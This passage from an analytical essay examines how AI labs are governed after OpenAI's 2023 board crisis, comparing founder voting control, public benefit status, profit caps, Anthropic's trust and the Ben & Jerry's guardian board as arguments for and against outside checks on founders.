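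Variant explains why xAI could drop its public benefit status so easily. Shareholders could remove it by the same vote that elects the board, so anyone who controlled the board could also decide whether the company had a public benefit to pursue. No outside body had the right to object. xAI lost very little formal protection when it dropped the status in May 2024, because its structure had never included anyone whose job was to defend the mission.

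### Labs that have disclosed less

SSI and Thinking Machines belong to a much larger group. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, by Rosenberg and Kotite, two partners at the venture firm Radical Ventures, counted more than 40 "NeoLabs" by June 2026. The term means startups founded by researchers to pursue long-term technical breakthroughs. Many focus on a particular technique. Reflection AI, for instance, concentrates on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and World Labs builds models that predict how an environment will change.

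Reflection AI and World Labs are both corporations, so neither uses the partnership form that OpenAI chose in 2019. Reflection AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) gives its legal name as Reflection AI, Inc., and World Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) name World Labs Technologies, Inc. But a legal name doesn't show who elects a company's directors or whether it is a public benefit corporation. SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025) called the company "Thinking Machines Lab Inc.", although Murati had set it up as a public benefit corporation.

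Less information is available about the structures of two other well-known startups, Periodic Labs and Humans&. Liam Fedus, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk founded Periodic Labs in 2025. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* describes a company that pairs AI systems with automated laboratories and hopes to discover a high-temperature superconductor. Humans& has five founders, including Andi Peng, a former Anthropic researcher, and Georges Harik, one of Google's first employees. Its backers include Nvidia, Google Ventures and Jeff Bezos, according to eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*.

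Humans& is probably not a pure nonprofit, because a pure nonprofit could not sell shares to investors like these. It could still have a nonprofit parent or a benefit trust. OpenAI and Anthropic both took billions of dollars from investors while an outside body held some or all of the power to choose their directors.

### How many took the label, and how many gave up control

The table gives the answers for seven labs. "Unknown" means the evidence does not show whether the company has a mission lock.

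| Lab | Legal form | Who elects the directors | Cap on returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Nevada benefit corporation until May 2024, then without that status | Shareholders; division of seats undisclosed | None reported |
| Safe Superintelligence | Regular for-profit, according to Reuters | Shareholders by default; division of seats undisclosed | None reported |
| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC | Shareholders, with 100 votes for each founding-team share; Murati has a majority of board votes (both reported, neither confirmed) | None reported |
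| Reflection AI | Corporation; PBC status unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| World Labs | Corporation; PBC status unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Periodic Labs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Humans& | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only three of the seven labs can be classified from the available evidence. Two of them, xAI and Thinking Machines, adopted public-benefit status, and xAI later dropped it. Excluding xAI, which predates the crisis, would leave one public-benefit corporation and one ordinary for-profit. There is no sign that any of the seven gave an outside body the power to appoint a director.

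The evidence for that count of zero is strongest for Thinking Machines, where the reported terms would leave an outside appointee unable to outvote Murati. For SSI, it depends on one clear sentence from Reuters. For Reflection AI, World Labs, Periodic Labs and Humans&, the only evidence is the absence of reports to the contrary.

That absence is still some evidence that the newer labs have no mission lock, because a lab that had one would have good reasons to advertise it. Variant argues that labs adopt the PBC form partly to reassure regulators and potential research hires, and a trust with real power over the board should reassure them more. Anthropic published a long account of its trust when the trustees were still entitled to only one board seat. A newer lab could have set up something similar without disclosing it, but it would have given up control and received little credit for doing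 so.

Variant also found in June 2026 that no other leading lab had built anything like Anthropic's trust. Anthropic has since given its founders a narrow majority of the general vote but kept the trust, and it went public with that combination on 19 November 2026, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Thinking Machines is a PBC and reportedly gives its founders even stronger voting rights, but it has nothing comparable to the trust.

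The title's claim holds for the few cases with good evidence, but "avoided" suggests that the founders considered a nonprofit board or a trust and rejected it, and the records of their choices don't show that. Most startup founders never consider either one. Thinking Machines also went further than returning to the usual startup arrangement, in which investors gradually gain board seats and a founder can eventually lose the company. Its reported terms protect the chief executive from the board more completely than a normal venture deal would, and more completely than Altman was ever protected at OpenAI.

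The seven labs are also a small and probably atypical part of the 40 or more that Rosenberg and Kotite counted. The table omits Ineffable Intelligence and Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), for example, both of which have raised more than $1 billion. Former OpenAI executives founded three of the seven labs, or four if Musk, who had co-chaired OpenAI, is counted. In the wider group, more than 40 founders came from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three leading labs combined. Most of them watched the OpenAI crisis from outside and may have drawn different lessons from it, or none.

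Suppliers can also influence a lab without holding votes or board seats, and they mattered more than shareholders in November 2023. Rosenberg and Kotite report that new labs typically spend well over half their money on computing, and that venture capital alone rarely covers it. Many labs therefore bring in chipmakers and cloud companies as investors, and Nvidia has invested in more of these labs than any venture firm has. Murati's reported terms would stop her directors from firing her, but a supplier could still withhold chips and her staff could still take jobs elsewhere.

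### The nonprofit exceptions

Some founders have still chosen the nonprofit form. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer kinds of AI system. Researchers with backgrounds in cryptography and other fields lead the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which describes itself as an independent nonprofit. They want to define safety precisely and design systems whose safety they can analyze before anyone uses them, much as cryptographers do with codes.

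These organizations are only loosely exceptions to the pattern. RESI develops definitions, mechanisms and demonstrations, and does not sell a frontier model in competition with OpenAI or Anthropic. That work presumably needs far less computing power, so its founders can do without the kind of investors OpenAI sought in 2019. These organizations are evidence that people worried about advanced AI still start nonprofits, but not that anyone since 2023 has put a nonprofit board in charge of a company that raises billions of dollars.

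Luthien, a small AI safety group, announced that it was moving from a nonprofit to a Delaware PBC for practical reasons. It had joined a San Francisco startup programme, running from January to April 2026, that accepted only for-profit companies. Grants arrived too slowly for a market in which businesses were rapidly adopting AI coding agents, and the US tax authority had not yet decided whether donations to the group would be tax-deductible.

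## The case for founder control

Vinod Khosla, who calls himself OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the company's directors for the November 2023 crisis. He wrote in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Information, that "the wrong boards can damage companies". He argued that an impressive title, such as Toner's at Georgetown, can make people wrongly believe they understand how startups innovate. He also accused the directors of misapplying effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and called it their "religion". He thought the public would lose as well as investors, because setting AI back would delay free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

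Khosla was defending his own investment, but Sutskever also blamed the board's inexperience. Yet Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, cast the deciding vote to fire Altman, and the company's chief technology officer supplied most of the evidence. A board of only technical insiders could have fallen out with Altman in the same way.

Greg Sands, the venture investor who commented on Murati's reported board vote, was more concerned about investors taking over. If a startup starts with two founders on its board and adds one investor after each funding round, the investors outnumber the founders after the third round and lead four to two after the fourth. With a board vote like Murati's, one founder could still outvote the other five directors, six votes to five. Sands told Garfinkle he considered this "a governance innovation". He also said Murati could ask for it because she had unusual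 ability and was raising money at "a moment of extreme leverage". Those reasons explain how she got the offer better than they show that founders in general should have such power.

Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures explained why investors might agree. If Thinking Machines failed, he reasoned, a company like Microsoft would probably pay one or two billion dollars for Murati and her team. Investors with preferred shares get their money back first, so a $2 billion deal would repay a $2 billion funding round, even if that round had bought only a fifth of the company. If the startup succeeded, they would own part of the next Meta or Google. Weiss lists three AI startups, Adept AI, Character.AI and Inflection, that reportedly made similar deals, letting Amazon, Google and Microsoft respectively hire their staff and license their technology, with the fees going to repay investors.

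But Butler's safety net only works if the company makes a deal while it still has something to sell. A founder who wins every board vote can turn down an offer and keep spending.

### A founder who can refuse

Founder control can also be defended on safety grounds. Investors who control a board can replace a chief executive who keeps delaying a profitable model, but investors can't remove a founder who controls the board and the votes that elect it. Safe Superintelligence says its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure. If its founders still hold most of the votes, they can also refuse demands to release a model early.

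Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control after it went public in 1984 through two classes of shares. They paid livable wages and opposed giving cows a synthetic growth hormone. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that a controlling founder will accept lower profits if the result is worth more to them than their own share of the loss. If a founder owns 10 percent of a company, a decision that costs it $50 million costs the founder $5 million and the other shareholders $45 million.

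A founder with voting control can put principles first without personally losing much money, but the same is true of bad decisions. Other people bear most of the financial loss, whether the founder is holding back a dangerous model or promoting a personal cause. Founders can also change their minds or sell, and then their votes no longer protect the mission. By 1999 Ben & Jerry's shares had fallen nearly 50 percent from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods conglomerate Unilever bought the company.

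### Formal control and bargaining power

Justin Stevens, another investor, told Garfinkle that terms like Murati's sometimes just put in writing the control a founder already has. Weiss develops a similar point into a theory of why outside control often fails. He asks whether governments should encourage or require structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and concludes that their benefits are too fragile to rely on. He does not claim that founders can be trusted with dangerous technology, but his conclusion still helps the case for founder control, because a founder who refuses to appoint outside directors gives up little if they add little protection.

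Informal control can come from investors and founders as well as suppliers. Venture firms usually provide money in stages, so their leverage grows as a startup's cash runs out. The startup can look for another investor, but new investors will wonder why the existing ones, who know it best, refused to invest more. Large technology companies have even more leverage over AI labs because they supply computing power and data as well as money. A famous founder also has leverage because he or she can threaten to leave.

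Weiss uses a simple model to show how such pressure could influence even directors who care only about society. In the model, a startup is about to release its first product, and a safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10 but make it less profitable. The startup is nearly out of money, and its investor threatens to let it close unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. Closing the company has a value of zero.

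| Value without the feature | Directors' choice if left alone | Directors' choice under pressure | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | Close (0) | Close (0) | 0 |
| −5 | Add the feature and release (5) | Close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | Add the feature and release (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

In the last row, the directors, who are neither corrupt nor weak, give in because an imperfect product is still better for society than no product. Only directors determined to avoid risk whatever the consequences would refuse, and Weiss thinks they would harm the public by withholding useful technology.

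But in the model, a founder who holds every vote and cares as much about society as the directors do makes the same three choices, because the founder still needs the investor's money to buy computers. The founder does better than the directors only if the investor needs that particular founder, and a founder that valuable would have the same bargaining power without extra votes.

The investor's threat also has to be credible. An investor normally loses its own stake if it lets a startup close, so the directors might reasonably refuse to give in. Microsoft was in a much stronger position in November 2023 because it could hire OpenAI's staff itself. Weiss accepts that outside directors have a better chance when a startup depends less on its investors, suppliers and founders. His argument is therefore a good reason to examine who supplies a lab as well as who votes, but it is only weak support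 for founder control.

### What outside directors know

Weiss separates two ways directors can harm the public. They may knowingly do harm because they benefit from it, which he calls a conflict cost, or they may misjudge the risk, which he calls a competence cost. Outside directors with no shares should have lower conflict costs but may have higher competence costs. The public is better off with whichever group has the lower total.

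Founders usually understand their technology better than anyone else on the board, especially before there is a product for others to examine. Even directors with strong technical backgrounds can't easily catch up, because they haven't spent months or years on the same problem. If the founders correctly tell the board that a feature is safe, outside directors may still block it because they suspect that money is biasing the founders' judgment.

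How much the founders' technical knowledge matters depends on the product. Weiss gives the example of an AI system that chooses targets for nuclear missiles. Anyone can see that losing control of it would be catastrophic, but only someone with technical knowledge can judge how likely that is, so the founders may be the better judges. With software that picks songs, the algorithm may be easy to understand but its effect on culture may not be, so a director with a background in public policy might be more useful than an engineer.

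Frontier models raise both kinds of question, and boards can recruit for both. In February 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit board included Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, as well as a retired general and a former head of the Gates Foundation. A larger difficulty is that directors often learn about a risk from the founders. Weiss notes that outside directors have no apparent reason to doubt a founder who warns them that a profitable product is dangerous. But if the founder says nothing, the founder's better technical knowledge protects no one. Toner and McCauley complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them. Giving him control would have removed the disagreement without giving anyone else better information.

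### Who a profit cap affects

Weiss also doubts that limiting investors' returns makes them care more about safety. A cap can only change the behaviour of people who invest mainly for the return, and many of the largest investors in AI have other reasons. Figures he cites show that deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7 percent of the money that went into generative AI startups in 2023 through mid-October. These companies may want early access to a technology or a large customer for their cloud services. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11 percent put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.

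A shareholder can also profit by doing business with the startup. Weiss points to reports that OpenAI did or discussed business with companies Altman had interests in, including the fusion startup Helion and the forum site Reddit. A cap on OpenAI equity would not have limited any gain Altman made through those companies.

More surprisingly, Weiss claims that a cap can make investors oppose safety spending. Suppose two shareholders each own half of a startup that they expect to sell for $100 million. A proposed safety feature is equally likely to raise the price to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million, because of its cost. On average it adds $5 million, so a shareholder with no cap can expect to gain $2.5 million and supports it.

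If the other shareholder can receive at most $50 million, they get that amount without the feature. With it, they get $45 million if things go badly and $50 million if things go well, an average loss of $2.5 million. If the cap were $5 million, they would receive $5 million in every case, so the feature wouldn't matter to them. A $500 million cap would never apply, so they would behave like the uncapped shareholder.

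The arithmetic is correct, but Weiss assumes that both shareholders can veto safety decisions. OpenAI's capped investors had no vote on the board, so their dislike of a safety feature would not have blocked it. A shareholder with a $50 million cap would also oppose a reckless product launch that had the same odds and the same effect on the sale price. Capped investors become more cautious about any gamble near the cap, including gambles with other people's safety. Weiss's objections also don't count against the cap's other purpose, sending very large profits to the nonprofit, except to the extent that investors can take their gains through other channels.

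### What ordinary corporate law allows

Founders who want to protect safety may not need an unusual legal form, if Weiss is right that the law already protects directors of an ordinary corporation who have a business reason for caution. Avoiding lawsuits, bad publicity or new regulation would be a sufficient reason. Under the business judgment rule, a shareholder who sues informed directors with no personal conflict must usually show that they acted in bad faith or made a decision so irrational that it wasted the company's assets.

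Investors can also promise in advance not to sue over certain decisions. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, allowed such a promise in 2023, provided it was narrow and reasonable. The promise does not protect directors who deliberately breach their duties. Weiss adds that venture firms almost never sue founders anyway, because other founders would hear about it and avoid those firms.

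Variant cites *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 case about the classified-ads site Craigslist, against this argument. The case is a difficult test for the argument because the people involved already controlled their company. Founder Craig Newmark and chief executive Jim Buckmaster held most of Craigslist's shares and ran it largely as a community service. eBay owned about 28 percent and had launched a competing site. The two men adopted a poison pill, a plan that heavily dilutes a shareholder who buys more stock, to stop eBay from one day taking over and changing Craigslist's culture. The judge cancelled the plan, refusing to accept a policy whose admitted aim was something other than the financial value of a for-profit corporation to its shareholders.

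The court let Newmark and Buckmaster keep a change to board elections that left eBay unable to elect a director. They kept control, but the court rejected their public-spirited reason for defending it. This fits Weiss's view fairly well, because he makes an exception for directors who openly admit to putting something else ahead of shareholders' wealth. Safe Superintelligence promises insulation only from "short-term" commercial pressure, a promise its founders could easily defend as good for the business in the long run.

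Fried and Reiter observe that managers of ordinary companies can get away with giving up profit when the sacrifice is "modest, subtle, or occasional", while a public benefit corporation allows sacrifices that are large, obvious and continuing. Delaying one model by a month is a modest sacrifice. Refusing to sell a lab's best model for years could be a large and continuing one, and a founder who had told everyone it was for humanity's sake would have a hard time calling it a business strategy.

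The other problem is that Weiss's point about reputation assumes any lawsuit would come from venture firms, which need good relations with future founders. eBay was a corporate investor with a competing business, much closer to the strategic investors he describes as dominating AI. PBC status therefore seems worth having for a lab that expects to make large sacrifices, and it doesn't require giving up founder control. Thinking Machines reportedly has both.

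### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Critics of structures like OpenAI's usually predict that mission-minded directors will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter think these directors may also do too much. They study "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors, answer to no investor, and can put a mission ahead of profit. Nobody can tie guardians' pay to a goal as broad as benefiting society or replace them for pursuing it badly. Fried and Reiter therefore think guardians may both harm investors and defeat their own mission, which they call "double trouble". They know of only three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with the investors' goals.

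When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board of 11. Unilever filled two seats, and the other nine directors, known as the independent directors, elected one another. Only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand, could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably considered damaging, and oversaw its charitable giving. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The first independent directors had served on the board before the sale.

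For two decades Unilever and the board mostly kept their disagreements private. In 2008, according to the board, the chief executive wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever dropped the plan.

The arrangement broke down over Israel, where a licensee, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream since the late 1980s. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop sales in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that the brand would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The board told NBC that this was not its position. Fried and Reiter argue that the mission Unilever had agreed to protect concerned matters such as sustainability and farming, and that the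 company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan". They think the board, led by Anuradha Mittal, had gone beyond that mission.

Politicians condemned the decision, and at least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The company faced lawsuits in the United States and Israel. Its shares fell by as much as 6 percent that month, cutting its market value by almost $10 billion, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. But Unilever had also just published disappointing results, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. New York's fund, which sold a $111 million stake, had held less than 0.1 percent of the company. The decision did harm Unilever, but Fried and Reiter don't show that the board caused most of the $10 billion loss.

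In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the indefinite rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic names. This turned him from a licensee into an owner, the opposite of what the directors wanted, and they sued. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective, a commitment later set at $2 million a year for at least ten years. It also agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, which Mittal would choose subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. The two sides then fought over the groups she chose and what the brand could say about Gaza and Donald Trump, and the board sued again in November 2024. Ben & Jerry's also accused Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its activism, according to Fortune (2026).

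Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025. During the separation, Magnum rewrote Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting time already served. That disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the two company appointees. Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would choose new directors. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court to let them challenge the changes.

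### Did the guardians have too much power, or too little?

Fried and Reiter call the arrangement a spectacular failure. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, so he is not completely detached, but the evidence that Unilever suffered is strong. The second half of "double trouble" is less convincing. The directors failed in Israel because Unilever controlled the operations and could transfer the business to Zinger over their objections. With fuller control, they might have succeeded and harmed Unilever even more.

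The same history supports the opposite conclusion, that the veto worked until the owner removed the directors. If the board's account is right, it kept a factory open. In 2021 Unilever could not simply replace the directors, and had to part with the Israeli business to undo their decision. Even after losing that dispute, the directors won payments for causes they supported. They lost their seats only when Magnum rewrote the bylaws, which suggests that their protection had a gap, not that it was useless. Fried and Reiter respond that the legality of Magnum's move is in dispute, and that for more than four years everyone had treated the directors as impossible to remove.

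Their more serious warning for founders is about successors. The people who joined the new board in 2000 had been quiet members of the old one, and nobody then expected a public fight with Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A founder who gives control to trusted colleagues also gives it to the successors those colleagues choose, and to the people chosen after them.

Fried and Reiter see the same two problems at OpenAI. The directors endangered everyone's investment, yet Altman stayed, while Sutskever and Murati, whom they describe as among the more safety-minded researchers, left to start competitors. The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is loose, because its directors had narrow powers over a profitable business, while OpenAI's had complete legal control of a company that could not survive without its staff. WilmerHale also ruled out product safety as the reason for firing Altman,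 and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives.

Supporters of founder control doubt that OpenAI's current directors will cause another crisis soon, but think the risk will grow as directors and circumstances change. OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints every director of the company. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the board in a year, but the nonprofit fills the empty seats. The company's charter also requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security.

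They think Anthropic has less of this risk, mainly because of its shareholder failsafe, which they call a "kill switch". They also found that in spring 2026 the trust elected four of the seven directors (57 percent), but that some decisions could require either 61 percent of the board or the approval of one director, apparently the one elected by preferred shareholders. Without that director's approval, the trust's four directors would need a fifth vote. These limits protect investors but make the trustees less able to protect the public.

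Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They base this on only two companies with fully protected guardians. They exclude longer-lasting examples such as Hershey, which a trust controls, and Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, because the trust and the foundation need the business to make money for their own causes. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves too few cases to estimate how often such arrangements fail.

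Even if their warning is right, it supports accountability to investors more clearly than founder control. They doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors answerable to people with money at risk. Under Murati's reported terms, investors could not replace her either. Unlike trustees, a founder owns part of the company and shares in its losses. But a founding team that used shares carrying 100 votes each to keep half the votes with about 1 percent of the stock would bear only about 1 percent of any loss in the company's value that it caused.

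## The case for an outside check on founders

In 2017 OpenAI's founders rejected a plan that would have put one of them in control. They had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email to Musk that this could lead to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil over avoiding AI*). Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they answered that he might choose to keep control as the company made progress, "despite current intent to the contrary" (Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

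Altman testified in 2026 that OpenAI's co-founders felt no single person should control AGI (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). They were also competing with Musk for power, and Sutskever later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, where the founders probably held most of the votes at first. But the case for an outside check doesn't depend on their motives, because a founder may be sincere today and use the same power differently in ten years, when nobody can take it back.

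### What a board is for

Garfinkle quoted Nnamdi Okike, the venture investor who doubted that many firms would accept Murati's reported terms, as saying that a decisive founder vote "invalidates the core function of the board". Okike described that function as providing a way to govern major decisions. Directors who are always outvoted can still ask questions, give advice or resign in protest, but they cannot block a decision. Garfinkle noted that Murati could choose not to vote. Even then, the other directors would have power only when she allowed it.

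Okike worried about investors and gave the decision to sell the company as his example. An ordinary board elected by shareholders would meet his objection, but it might also approve a dangerous product that would make the shareholders rich. The case for an outside check therefore also requires that someone who does not stand to profit from the decision be able to overrule the founder.

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said that a nonprofit's directors choose the chief executive, judge the results, and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission, but do not manage the organization (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model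 turned out to be safe.

Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was commenting on facts they still had to prove. But his reasoning is sound, because a board that waits to see whether an unreviewed model does harm will sometimes find out too late to prevent it.

Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, defended OpenAI's directors ten days after they fired Altman. In *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (Skeet, 2023), she argued that nonprofit directors have a special duty to make sure the organization meets its mission, and have cause to act if they think the chief executive is failing to do so. She thought slower progress was a worthy goal if OpenAI's mission called for it, even if it put off investors.

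Skeet did not yet know what the directors thought Altman had concealed, so she could defend their authority to fire him more strongly than their reasons. She also criticized them. Directors must manage an organization's assets prudently, and OpenAI could not do research or release products if most of its staff quit. One director had written a paper that seemed to criticize OpenAI's approach to safety and praise a competitor's. Skeet thought that director should have resigned before writing it. Directors who answer to no investor still owe the organization loyalty and competent oversight.

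### Relying on one person's judgment

Even an excellent founder will make mistakes over many hard decisions. Suppose a founder has to make ten decisions that could end in disaster, and gets each one right 95 percent of the time. The chance of at least one disastrous mistake is about 40 percent. If a board independently catches half of the founder's mistakes, the chance falls to about 22 percent. These numbers are invented, and a real board would also block some safe products, but the example shows how much a second opinion can help even when the first is usually right.

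A board needs information to do its part. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. Directors who know only what the founder tells them will tend to repeat the founder's mistakes.

The corporate law scholars Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argued in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* that even people who think a founder is brilliant should want a check. SpaceX had acquired xAI that February and was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Wang and Binnie, SpaceX stated in its filing that only holders of its supervoting shares could remove Musk as chief executive or chair, and Musk would control those shares. He was 54, and Bebchuk and Kastiel asked whether investors could be certain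 that he would still be a suitable leader at 74 or 84. If he died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to heirs or trustees whom the company had not named.

They also pointed out that Musk could sell much of his stake without losing control, and could spend as much time as he liked on other companies. They were concerned about investors' money, but a distracted or declining leader is at least as worrying at an AI lab. Their first argument, that investors can believe a founder will create the most value without knowing how the founder will share it with them, also applies to AI labs. A founder can be the best person in the world at building AI and still accept too much risk on behalf of everyone else.

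In *Letter to SpaceX re* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026), three officials responsible for large public pension funds asked SpaceX to give every share one vote or, failing that, to have its supervoting shares expire within seven years of the public offering. The expiry would give founders time to pursue an unpopular plan without letting them keep control forever. But a frontier lab could release many generations of models in seven years.

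Outside trustees can also have bad judgment. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing the five trustees of Anthropic's trust was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Founder control depends on the character of even fewer people, and Anthropic's trustees at least serve one-year terms.

### A duty that officials can enforce

In April 2025 a group of legal scholars, AI researchers and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's nonprofit from giving up control of the business. OpenAI planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit shares in it. The signatories of the letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), included Bebchuk, ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

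They argued that the change would replace a duty to the public, which the two attorneys general could enforce, with a PBC's much weaker duty, which only shareholders could enforce. Those shareholders would also have the strongest financial reasons to want less caution. Thinking Machines, a PBC with no nonprofit parent, is already in that position.

OpenAI said that its unusual structure put it at a disadvantage in competing for investors and staff. The signatories replied that OpenAI's purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, not to build it first. Beating other companies would serve that purpose only if humanity were better off with OpenAI in the lead, and the main reason to think so was the legal duty that OpenAI wanted to remove. They said a higher price for the nonprofit's control could not solve the problem either, and compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling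 control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

That argument is very strong against removing an existing check but weaker as a demand that new companies adopt one. OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard and had benefited from the promise, while a founder who never made such a promise doesn't break one by keeping control. The signatories also conceded in a footnote that a commercial enterprise could in principle build AGI responsibly. But OpenAI made its promise because investors' interests may diverge from the public's, and that danger is the same at any lab.

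### Is an outside board the only internal check?

Investors, minority shareholders, safety committees and employees can all restrain a founder in some circumstances, so critics who say that founder control removes a lab's only internal check are overstating the problem.

| Check | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Investor vetoes | A sale or funding round that investors oppose | A dangerous product that investors expect to be profitable |
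| Minority shareholders' rights | Some self-dealing, usually through a lawsuit afterwards | An honest but reckless decision, in most cases |
| Safety committee | A release, if the committee has that power | A founder who can overrule or abolish the committee |
| Staff who can leave | Almost anything, if enough of them act together | A decision that most staff support or don't know about |
| Whistleblowers | Concealment of a danger | The dangerous decision itself, unless someone with power acts |

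Investors can also insist on a more conventional board in a later funding round if a company's performance disappoints them. But a lab that ignores safety and makes large profits won't disappoint them, so its founder could keep the same terms or get better ones.

Minority shareholders can sue, but founders can sometimes make this very difficult. A recent Texas law lets a public company set a minimum stake of up to 3 percent of its stock for shareholders who want to sue on its behalf. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported when SpaceX bought xAI, 3 percent would be $37.5 billion. Levine and colleagues thought Musk would probably be the only shareholder who could meet the requirement. They also objected to a reported plan to send shareholders' claims under federal securities law to private arbitration, which would rule out class actions.

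A safety committee can act sooner than a court and use a milder power than dismissal. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had formally requested delays to models twice, according to Not for Private Gain (2026). That committee belongs to the nonprofit, so the company's chief executive cannot simply abolish it. In an ordinary company, a safety committee gets its authority from the board, so if one founder wins every board vote, the committee can delay a model only for as long as the founder allows.

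Employees have the most powerful check on the list, as OpenAI's staff proved in 2023, but they used it to bring back a chief executive. Musk apparently told Sutskever and Brockman in 2017 that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once a company was on track to AGI it would be "much more important than any individual". Researchers who leave one at a time may make the company less cautious. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, left after learning at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve her team. She testified that OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without that kind of work.

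Whistleblowers need to be able to report to someone who can act on their concerns. A good policy can protect people who speak up, and by July 2025 OpenAI had published its full policy on raising concerns, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). But Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to the outside directors because they had the power to act on it. Under Murati's reported terms, directors who received the same memo would not have had that power. For this reason, the sociologist Ferreras argues that companies need to change their design as well as protect whistleblowers.

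Weiss thinks ordinary corporations already provide most of the accountability critics want from unusual structures. He has a point when a company's directors can outvote its founder, but otherwise the remaining checks mostly protect investors' money, take effect only after harm is done, or require much of the staff to rebel. Of the internal checks here, only an independent board can lawfully replace a chief executive for endangering the public without waiting for harm or financial loss.

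### Does the failure in 2023 discredit the idea?

OpenAI's board had the power to fire the company's chief executive, but when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, he was reinstated within five days. Supporters of founder control can reasonably ask why another startup would copy that structure.

The board lost partly because the directors used their power badly. They had not checked much of their evidence, and they said almost nothing in public while Altman's allies campaigned for his return. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If the directors had had their evidence ready and explained themselves on the first day, they might still have lost, but the staff would have had a reason to hesitate.

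The staff's letter is also weaker evidence against the directors than its 747 signatures make it seem. According to Sarkariforms, Campbell told the jury that she signed it because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She is one witness, speaking more than two years later, and nobody knows how many others shared her reason. Still, employees could think the board had good reasons to distrust Altman and sign anyway to save the company.

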